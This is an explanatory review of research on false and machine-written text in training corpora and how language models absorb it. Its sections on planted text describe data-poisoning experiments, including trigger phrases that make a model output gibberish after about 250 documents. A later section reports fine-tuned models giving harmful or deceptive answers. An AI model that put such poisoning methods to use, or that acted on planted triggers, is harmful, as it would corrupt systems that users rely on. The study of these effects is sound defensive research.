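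Wiki Education expected to find citations to sources that did not exist, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources in which the information did not appear. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Wiki Education points out that this does not show whether the sentences are true, so the figure is not a rate of false claims. But if such a sentence is false, it already cites a reputable source, without a journalist having to repeat the error first.

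Translation can also introduce errors into articles that were sound in the original language. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays translators who use language models to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, an editor who checked a few of the translations found swapped sources and unsourced additions. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Editors responded with a rule that any of the association's translators who receives four warnings in six months about text that fails verification will be blocked after another offence.

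The amount of machine-written text in Wikipedia as a whole is harder to estimate. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, an earlier study whose abstract appears in The Living Library, set its detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles and a smaller share of French, German and Italian ones. The flagged articles tended to be lower in quality and were often self-promotional.

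Wikipedia's volunteers have since tightened their rules on AI-generated text. In February 2026, German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban text written or edited with language models (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). English Wikipedia followed on 20 March with a ban on using the models to generate or rewrite articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Its previous guideline had only banned using them to write new articles from scratch. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own prose if the model adds no content (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

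Enforcement seems to reduce the use of machine-written text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of its students' work that the detector Pangram flagged as machine-written peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after staff began warning participants and removing the text. Part of the fall may be due to participants disguising such text better, since Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

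Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has no such volunteers, and a language model drafts and maintains it. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, judged its accuracy poor but found it good at turning up obscure details. DiResta and Robertson (2026) noticed that it appeared not to have updated any article since 24 April, so any errors it had then were presumably still there in August.

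Text from language models is spreading faster on the web that developers crawl than on Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from 5.1 million Common Crawl pages that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links pointing to them, a group that includes Wikimedia. Scientific papers have changed the most. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive, were written with help from a language model at the end of 2025. Both estimates include human writing that a model only polished, so they do not show how many errors the models added.

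A detail invented by a chatbot can enter a later model's training data when a user pastes it into an article and the next corpus includes that article, perhaps several times. Researchers have repeatedly documented chatbots inventing details and users pasting them into articles. It is harder to observe the errors entering a model through its training data, and the closest thing to a worked example is a meaningless phrase.

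### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy, which forms images with a beam of electrons, is a common technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist. In November 2022, a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Retraction Watch (2025), which covers errors and fraud in science, later found the phrase in nearly two dozen articles.

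*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes two separate errors that seem to have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In the first, software that digitised two papers from the 1950s read straight across their two-column pages, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second was a mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Papers by Iranian scientists used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

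Publishers were slow to remove the phrase. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 after finding problems with it and other articles. Elsevier at first told Retraction Watch that an editor accepted the wording as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

To find out whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, as did later models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

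That inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and a larger model memorises more rare phrases from any source. GPT-3's Common Crawl data ran from 2016 to 2019, so it cannot have learned the phrase from the many papers published in the 2020s. It could have learned it from the scans, from the early Iranian papers or from both. The test also used text that leads up to the error, so it does not show that a model would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student who asked how to photograph a cell.

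Models may then have passed the phrase on to new papers, but this is less certain. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that a model had learned it from a scan and that fraudulent authors had copied the model's text. The phrase did become more common in the 2020s, which fits his explanation. But repeated mistranslation, or authors copying from one another, would also cause such a rise, and no one has shown that a particular paper got the phrase from a chatbot.

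The phrase is hard to remove from future corpora even though the error is now well known. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

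## How much false text does it take before a model repeats it?

The share of a corpus that is false and the number of documents that make one false claim are separate quantities, and they can affect a model differently. If about 2% of the documents contain an error, a model trained on them will not necessarily repeat any particular one, because the errors may be spread over millions of subjects, with each false claim appearing only once or twice. A corpus that is almost entirely accurate can still contain the same myth ten thousand times.

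The number of false documents is a better guide to whether a model will repeat a claim than their share of all the training data, but only when compared with the amount of text that gives the true answer. Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the proportions in its text, and accurate pages about football do little to correct a false sentence about medicine. Two hundred false documents could therefore matter a great deal on a subject that few people write about.

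### Two diseases

Suppose a corpus the size of C4, which has 365 million documents, contains 40 accurate pages about a rare disease and 400,000 about a common one. Another 200 pages falsely claim that a certain herb cures the rare disease, and 200 more make the same claim about the common one. The page counts are invented.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pages | 40 | 400,000 |
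| False pages | 200 | 200 |
| False share of the corpus | 0.00005% | 0.00005% |
| False share of pages on the disease | 83% | 0.05% |

A model that reproduced these proportions would usually recommend the herb for the rare disease and almost never for the common one. It would take 2 million false pages to reach 83% on the common disease.

If training upweighted all 40 accurate pages on the rare disease eightfold, as GPT-3's training did with Wikipedia, they would count as 320 pages, and the false share would fall to 38%.

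The common disease is also more vulnerable to false text than the table suggests, because most of the 400,000 accurate pages may never mention the herb. If only 400 of them do, the 200 false pages make up a third of the pages on that question. A newly invented claim about a famous subject can have about as little accurate text addressing it as a claim about an obscure one.

Models also know less about obscure subjects to begin with. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that groups questions by the popularity of their subjects, found that GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones, with an overall average of 31%.

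### Planted text

Researchers can measure the effect of false text directly by planting it in a corpus and training a model on that corpus. In an early experiment of this kind, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. In one version, 0.1% of the tokens came from planted dialogues that gave wrong or biased answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California, and 50 product comparisons.

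Zhang and colleagues then gave the models standard post-training and tested them on new wordings of the questions. The models preferred the planted answers more often than models trained without the dialogues. One model with planted answers gave the area of Texas as 121,500 square miles, less than half the real figure. Post-training therefore does not reliably remove a falsehood that a model learned in pretraining.

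The amount of planted text was large, however. If it was split equally among the hundred comparisons, each had about a million tokens. A share of 0.1% is also about fifty times what the Pravda network's pages would have in one monthly crawl. Zhang and colleagues also reported an effect at 0.001%, but only for a different attack, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

Every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, so the share of planted text and the number of planted documents always rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by giving larger models more clean text. They pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on corpora containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These documents were again meant to make a model produce gibberish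 after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either behaviour would survive realistic post-training.

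The experiments also did not test whether a model would come to repeat a false fact. Clean text contains nothing about what should follow a made-up trigger phrase, so adding more of it provides no competing answer. The finding probably applies to falsehoods that no accurate text contradicts, such as Wikipedia's invented Bicholim conflict before anyone exposed it. It is much weaker evidence about falsehoods on vaccines or the shape of the Earth, where accurate text is plentiful.

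Even for planted behaviours, the number of documents is not always decisive. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. With 500 planted examples, adding clean examples weakened the planted behaviour once each batch (the group of examples used for one adjustment of the model's weights) contained less than one planted example on average. With 1,500 planted examples, the behaviour persisted even when up to 400,000 clean ones were added. Another fine-tuning study, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found that the percentage of planted examples in the dataset mattered, not their number.

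The share of bad text does affect how well a model works in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched models with and without a fraction ε of corrupted tokens. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text (the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse predictions). Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training length. They proved that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε, a would normally be 2, so halving a small amount of corruption would cut the damage to a quarter, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. A single myth on 200 pages would hardly change Δ, even if it changed the model's answers about that myth.

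### False facts

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical text in a model's training data. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The rise was in responses to adversarial prompts, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that standard benchmarks did not detect the damage.

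The planted text was 0.001% of the total, but this figure is not a general threshold, because all 2,000 articles were about vaccines. The same million tokens of errors would probably have had no measurable effect on any one subject if they had been spread over a thousand. The rise may have been fairly small because there is also plenty of accurate text about vaccines.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the proportion of false statements in that text. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to 55–64% when at least 90% were. The share of false answers increased with the share of false statements but stayed below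 it, presumably because the models had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining.

One of Churina and colleagues' results does not fit the argument about scarcity. If obscure facts were generally easier to overwrite, we would expect specialised facts to shift more than common, concrete ones, but they shifted less, although the mixture was the same for each. The experiment covered only 52 facts, too few to be conclusive, and did not vary how much true text the models had seen beforehand.

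Estimates of how many documents it takes to implant a fact in a finished model vary widely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100, and 32% after 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that false facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents and less plausible ones needed more. The studies used different facts and tests. Both trained on concentrated false text, so neither estimate applies to a pretraining corpus.

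How often a model repeats a falsehood also depends on the type of question. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. On direct tests, the models preferred the wrong capital 95.8–100% of the time. They then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from the answers. The rule picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. So a model that reliably recites a falsehood may not use it consistently. Even so, the rule also picked the correct capital less often, sometimes because inconsistent answers pointed to a third city.

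In one experiment, further training on accurate text that left out the affected countries did not correct the false answers. The number of answers starting with the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress these answers. This supports comparing false documents with the true text on the same subject, not with the rest of the corpus.

### Training a model against what it has learned

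Training on false statements can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

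They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with how its developers want it to behave, such as harmful or deceptive ones. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the model's initial confidence that the training answers were wrong. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still put more probability on the true answers.

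In a more realistic test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false version of a news event at a time, for 12 events. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. Others came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the false version was true. The coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and measurements of the trained model's internal state suggest that this account usually replaced the true version. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, so screening for harmful content would not have caught the problem.

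Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. The comparison of the two framings supports this, although the datasets also differed in wording. If this explanation is right, a model that fully absorbs a falsehood will repeat it more consistently but may otherwise behave better. The researchers tested only fine-tuning on false answers, without the accurate text that surrounds errors in pretraining, so ordinary errors in a corpus may not have this effect.

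### Misinformation that nobody planted

Most of these experiments used text written for the purpose, often by software, with nothing disputing the false claim. Real misinformation varies more in its details, and people often post rebuttals in the same thread.

Tian and Rizoiu provide the best evidence on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

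Models trained on the misleading posts made the claim about arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. The posts made up 1.76% of the text in a short training run, a far larger share than any one story would have in a full corpus. The experiment therefore shows that real posts can have this effect, but not how many it would take in practice.

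Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, and others gave 133, 13 or 18. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, passages that mentioned arrests for arson produced the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that mentioned charges never produced it. Posts that give different figures can therefore reinforce the same story, whereas scattered, unrelated mistakes would not, so counting exact matches for a false claim will miss some of the text that leads a model to repeat it.

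False text may be even more effective when it is varied. *Believe It or Not* compared training on 40,000 different documents with repeated training on 2,000, keeping the total amount of training the same. For one implausible claim, the model's acceptance rate was 80% with the larger set and 50% with the smaller. A myth that thousands of people describe in their own words may therefore have more influence than a single article copied thousands of times, even if deduplication doesn't remove the copies.

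Rebuttals should make a model less likely to repeat a false claim, although an article that refutes a claim usually has to state it first. The text around a claim can also help indicate whether it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels depend on how the article presents each event, so they are only a rough proxy for misinformation. But if false claims cluster in the same way, a model can improve its predictions by learning what unreliable pages look like. It could then reproduce a conspiracy site's claims when predicting text from that site, without repeating them elsewhere.

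## What does a model learn when its training texts contradict each other?

When training texts contain incompatible versions of a fact, pretraining does not require the model to choose between them, so its weights can store more than one. Researchers call this an intra-memory conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) contrasts it with a context-memory conflict, in which a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training.

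A model with an intra-memory conflict may answer a question differently when it is reworded. Each answer usually gives only one version of the fact, with no sign that the model has also learned another. Which version appears depends on how common each one is in the corpus and on whether the false versions agree with one another.

### Frequency matching

In the simplest account, the model gives each version a probability equal to its share of the mentions in the training text. This is called frequency matching, and it minimised the model's loss in the example of the smashed mirror. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that an idealised learner with unlimited data predicts the average of its sources' predictions. If software then picks answers at random according to those probabilities, the model cannot do better on average than its best source.

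The software that runs a model often picks answers differently, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answers, and near zero the software almost always picks the most probable one. The output is then usually the most common answer among the sources, even if fewer than half of them give it.

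Suppose a corpus mentions a minor composer's birthplace 100 times, and 40 of the mentions give the right town. The 60 errors might be spread evenly over ten other towns. Or 45 of them might give the same wrong town, perhaps because a popular biography did, with the remaining 15 spread over nine others. The table shows how often a frequency-matching model would give the right town.

| Temperature | Errors scattered over ten towns | 45 errors name the same town |
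|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 44% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In both cases 60% of the mentions are false. The right answer wins against scattered errors and loses once enough of the errors agree.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where errors are easy to measure. They trained models with 50 million weights on the moves of players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. Weak players make different blunders, so a particular blunder is rarely the most common move. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, and they measured less variety in that dataset.

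Experiments with arithmetic gave a similar result. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the answers in a late stage of their training. At a similar error rate, a model's own mistakes did more damage than random ones because they followed patterns.

Real models match frequencies only roughly. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model could recall at different points in pretraining and counted how often each fact's subject and answer had appeared together since the previous check. Recall was better for frequent facts, but the model forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

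In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a larger departure from majority voting. They continued the pretraining of models with 4 to 8 billion weights on a mixture of text supporting a set of facts and text contradicting them. When a third of the mixture was contradictory, two of the models chose the original answers 41.5% and 37.6% less often, although most of the mixture still supported them. However, the proportions applied to the mixture as a whole, so for some questions a model may have seen mainly contradictory text.

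### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

Frequency matching favours the true answer only if it is the most common one. Training might still favour true answers more than their frequency alone would predict, for example because they are more consistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

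In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15, a mistake that could not be predicted from the problem. In another version, the errors were coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. A model could learn this rule as easily as the correct one.

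Earlier studies usually measured preference with a pairwise test, which compares the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This test is misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over twelve wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 4%. The right answer is then more probable in every comparison, even though the model gives half its probability to wrong answers.

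Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

The sum covers every wrong solution the problem-generating software could have produced, an average of about 12 per problem. Since each problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many different errors are possible. A higher score indicates a preference for the right answer.

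| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The correct answer had a nine-point advantage over random errors in the model with 86 million weights and no advantage in the smaller models. In the pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points for the largest model, and all the others also showed a strong preference for the correct answer.

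The low shares at small sizes do not mean that small models prefer errors. As a control, Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without errors, where the correct share should be close to 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million weights but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest model was bad at the mathematics and gave a third of its probability to wrong answers it had never seen. This weakness could hide a small preference for the truth in small models. On a second corpus, without contradictory pairs of problems, the correct share was 59.4% at 86 million weights and already 57.6% at 12 million.

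When the false solutions followed one of the main coherent rules, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. They chose it in slightly under 50% of pairs, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov counted only solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. Their preference depended on which solution was more frequent in training. In one test, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

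Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with Wikipedia text. He replaced names consistently throughout a set of paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on equal amounts of altered and original text. The models preferred the original paragraph in 46–49% of pairs. Such a corpus contains nothing that shows which set of names is real.

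The exception was a coherent false rule that added a fixed amount to the first product in an arithmetic problem and left the other steps correct. With this rule, the right answer's share was 55.6% in the model with 86 million weights. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so the results do not show that models never favour truth over a consistent error.

The larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, showed a similar contrast, with a correct share of about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against a coherent rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that varied from problem to problem but depended on one visible digit, so that a model could learn to predict them. The correct share then fell to 43–45%. The right answer still scored better than the particular error that the digit selected, and the low share may only reflect these models' lower confidence in arithmetic. Each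 of the larger models trained on less than half of its corpus.

The paper's title reflects Krestnikov's original argument that training favours truth because a correct rule describes the data more compactly than a collection of errors. His main evidence was that the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79% when he replaced one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random. But the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the score rose only because the false probability was split between two answers, and he withdrew the argument. In another test, making a false rule more complicated, with up to 64 constants to store, did not increase the correct share either.

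Splitting makes the pairwise test a poor measure of preference, but splitting can still help a model answer correctly. Krestnikov had the models write solutions to new problems, always taking the most probable next token. At 86 million weights, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every size, even where the correct share showed no preference. Random errors probably did less harm because no single error was common enough to become the most probable continuation.

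### Where the conflict appears inside a model

These results describe what models output, but researchers can also look for the point inside a model at which two versions of a fact compete. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state, and then converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to the states of earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

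The logit lens shows what information is present at a layer but not whether the layer affects the answer, which activation patching can test. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If copying the state of one layer turns the answer "Lyon" into "Paris", that layer influences which city the model names.

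Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, applied both methods to four models with 1.2 to 4 billion weights. They trained the models further on biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies contradicted each other about a university or an employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers made up these names from random letters so that the models would not already know them. They also trained a comparison copy of each model on the same people without the contradictory biographies.

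For the people with two biographies, the models gave the contradictory version in 486 to 503 of the 1,000 cases. Frequency matching would predict about the same result, since each version appeared in one biography.

Pham and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure entropy across layers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible answers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly with and without the contradictory biographies until about layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the model without them but rose towards 1 in the model with them. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even choice between two answers. The other three models followed a similar pattern, so the competition between the two versions seems to become visible only in the last few layers.

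To test whether those layers determine the answer, the researchers copied a layer's state from the comparison model into the conflicted model and counted how often this changed the contradictory answer back to the original one. They repeated the test with real facts from *DynamicQA*, a set of questions about settled, changing and disputed facts. The figures are for the most effective layer in each model.

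| Model | Answers changed, invented people | Answers changed, real facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

More precise interventions worked better, but they were still less effective for real facts than for invented people. When Pham and colleagues amplified the 30 attention heads (small components within a layer) that contributed most to the original answer, they changed 84–99% of answers about invented people and 48–78% of answers about real facts. They found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers for real facts. Real names also appear in many contexts in a model's earlier training text, which probably makes the two versions harder to separate.

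Pham and colleagues created even the conflicts about real facts artificially, by training the models on passages in which they had replaced the true answer with a false one. A contradiction that a model learns from thousands of web pages during pretraining might be even harder to change. They also examined only attention heads, although other components help to recall facts. In addition, the logit lens is less reliable in early layers.

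The researchers looked for a common set of heads that settles every conflict and did not find one. Their results fit a simpler arrangement in which different components recall each version and the stronger signal determines the answer. If that is right, the model does not compare the evidence for the two claims, and the wording of a question could change the answer by strengthening one signal without adding evidence.

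### Disputed and settled questions

Experiments with invented people and planted errors leave out contradictions that come from real disagreement. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 694 disputed questions from Wikipedia articles that editors regard as controversial. They searched the edit histories for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back, then used a language model to turn each pair of words into a question with two possible answers, such as which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most. They compared these with 2,500 settled questions, such as who wrote the screenplay of a film.

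The three models tested, with 7 billion weights each, first answered from parametric memory, then answered again with a passage that supported a particular answer. All three adopted the passage's answer less often on disputed questions than on settled ones, by 2 to 15 percentage points. This is surprising because the researchers expected disputed facts to leave competing answers in the weights, so one might expect a passage to sway the models more easily on those questions.

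Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the experiment and added three Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. The six models changed their answer to match the passage on 59–74% of the settled questions and 48–60% of the disputed ones. They repeated their first answer despite the passage on 3–5% of the settled questions and 6–9% of the disputed ones. Dey and colleagues also criticise how the dataset identifies facts that change over time, but this does not affect the disputed questions.

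The result is fairly reliable, but its explanation is less clear. Marjanović and colleagues attribute the resistance to intra-memory conflict. Another possibility is that the models knew less about the settled facts, many of which concern obscure films and people, whereas controversial topics are usually well known. According to Dey and colleagues, the original three models answered only 17–23% of the settled questions correctly without a passage, so they often had little stored knowledge that could compete with it. Marjanović and colleagues found only a weak link between a subject's popularity and the effect of a passage, which counts against this possibility, but they measured it on facts that change over time.

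The disputed questions also vary in quality. Editors may revert a change because it is badly written or wrong, and the researchers' filters cannot catch every such case. The people who checked the questions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models were not noticeably less certain about disputed facts, either. Marjanović and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how much they varied. Neither study found that answers to disputed questions consistently varied more than answers to settled ones, so asking a model the same question repeatedly is not a reliable way to find out whether its training texts disagreed.

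Good evidence can still help. When Su and colleagues gave their models the text supporting an original fact along with the question, the models chose the original answer as often as before, no matter how much contradictory text they had trained on. The test covered facts the models had known before they saw the contradictory text, and these may be easier to restore than answers they never preferred.

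### Which contradictions cancel out

Scattered mistakes are the least likely to mislead a model. If a thousand pages give a scientist's birth year and fifty of them contain unrelated typing errors, the right year is still far more common than any wrong one. Large models as well as small ones should therefore favor the right year, as long as they roughly match the frequencies in their training texts. The extra preference that Krestnikov found for correct answers, beyond their frequency, is a much weaker reason for optimism, because it was only a few percentage points in models with at most 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics.

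A majority vote does not help when a fact is mentioned only a few times. Many of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia are between two articles, and the corpus may contain little else about an obscure fact. If each version has one source, the model could learn either, much as the models did with the two biographies of Niels Cavalli. Other differences between the texts, such as how formal or reputable they are, could decide which version it learns.

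A model is more likely to learn an error when many writers make the same one. A popular myth usually has a standard form, so its false mentions all support one claim instead of being split among several, and the model needs more true mentions to learn the truth. Krestnikov's experiments with coherent rules show this under controlled conditions, but only in small models and in mathematics, where a model might be expected to find inconsistencies more easily than in history or medicine. The TruthfulQA results are indirect evidence that the same thing happened in GPT-3, which is far larger.

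Texts that repeat a false claim sometimes disagree on its details but agree on its substance, as with the story of mass arson arrests during Australia's bushfires. Following the majority of texts might remove an unusual figure from such a story, but the false event would remain. When an old fact conflicts with a new one, more texts may also state the old one, because people have had longer to write about it.

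## Do models learn which sources to trust?

Ordinary training might teach a language model to make more use of text that looks reliable, even though nobody has told it which sources are. A model that only matched frequencies would count a claim in a medical textbook and its denial on a fringe forum as one mention each. But training favours whatever improves prediction, and the content of a reliable page helps to predict other pages, because accurate texts describe the same world and so tend to agree. If Wikipedia gives a writer's birthplace as Lyon, newspaper profiles and library catalogues will probably give the same town. Claims on unreliable pages match other texts less often.

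A model could favor reliable sources during training by learning more from text that looks reliable. It could also do so when it answers a question, if it has stored several versions of a claim and gives the one that careful writers would give.

### Two invented sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models absorb more from reliable sources. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on facts about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by meaningless aliases, so Cleopatra might become "xyz".

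Some of the training texts were definitions, which linked an alias to a person. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (answer: queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string that stood for a source. Definitions with the reliable tag named the right person, so they agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag named the wrong person. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when the questions and answers described somebody who had lived in the UK.

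In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags. All the definitions were correct, and nothing in the training text rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model then answered more questions correctly about the new aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with its own random tags and aliases. During training the model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so it seems to have memorised both but used those with the reliable tag more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

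The effect depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. A model may therefore learn a mistake from a usually accurate source more readily than a correction from a usually inaccurate one.

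The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion weights. The researchers had expected this, because a model could only tell that a definition was wrong if it already knew, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. The trend may therefore reflect how many facts the larger models knew rather than greater skill at judging sources.

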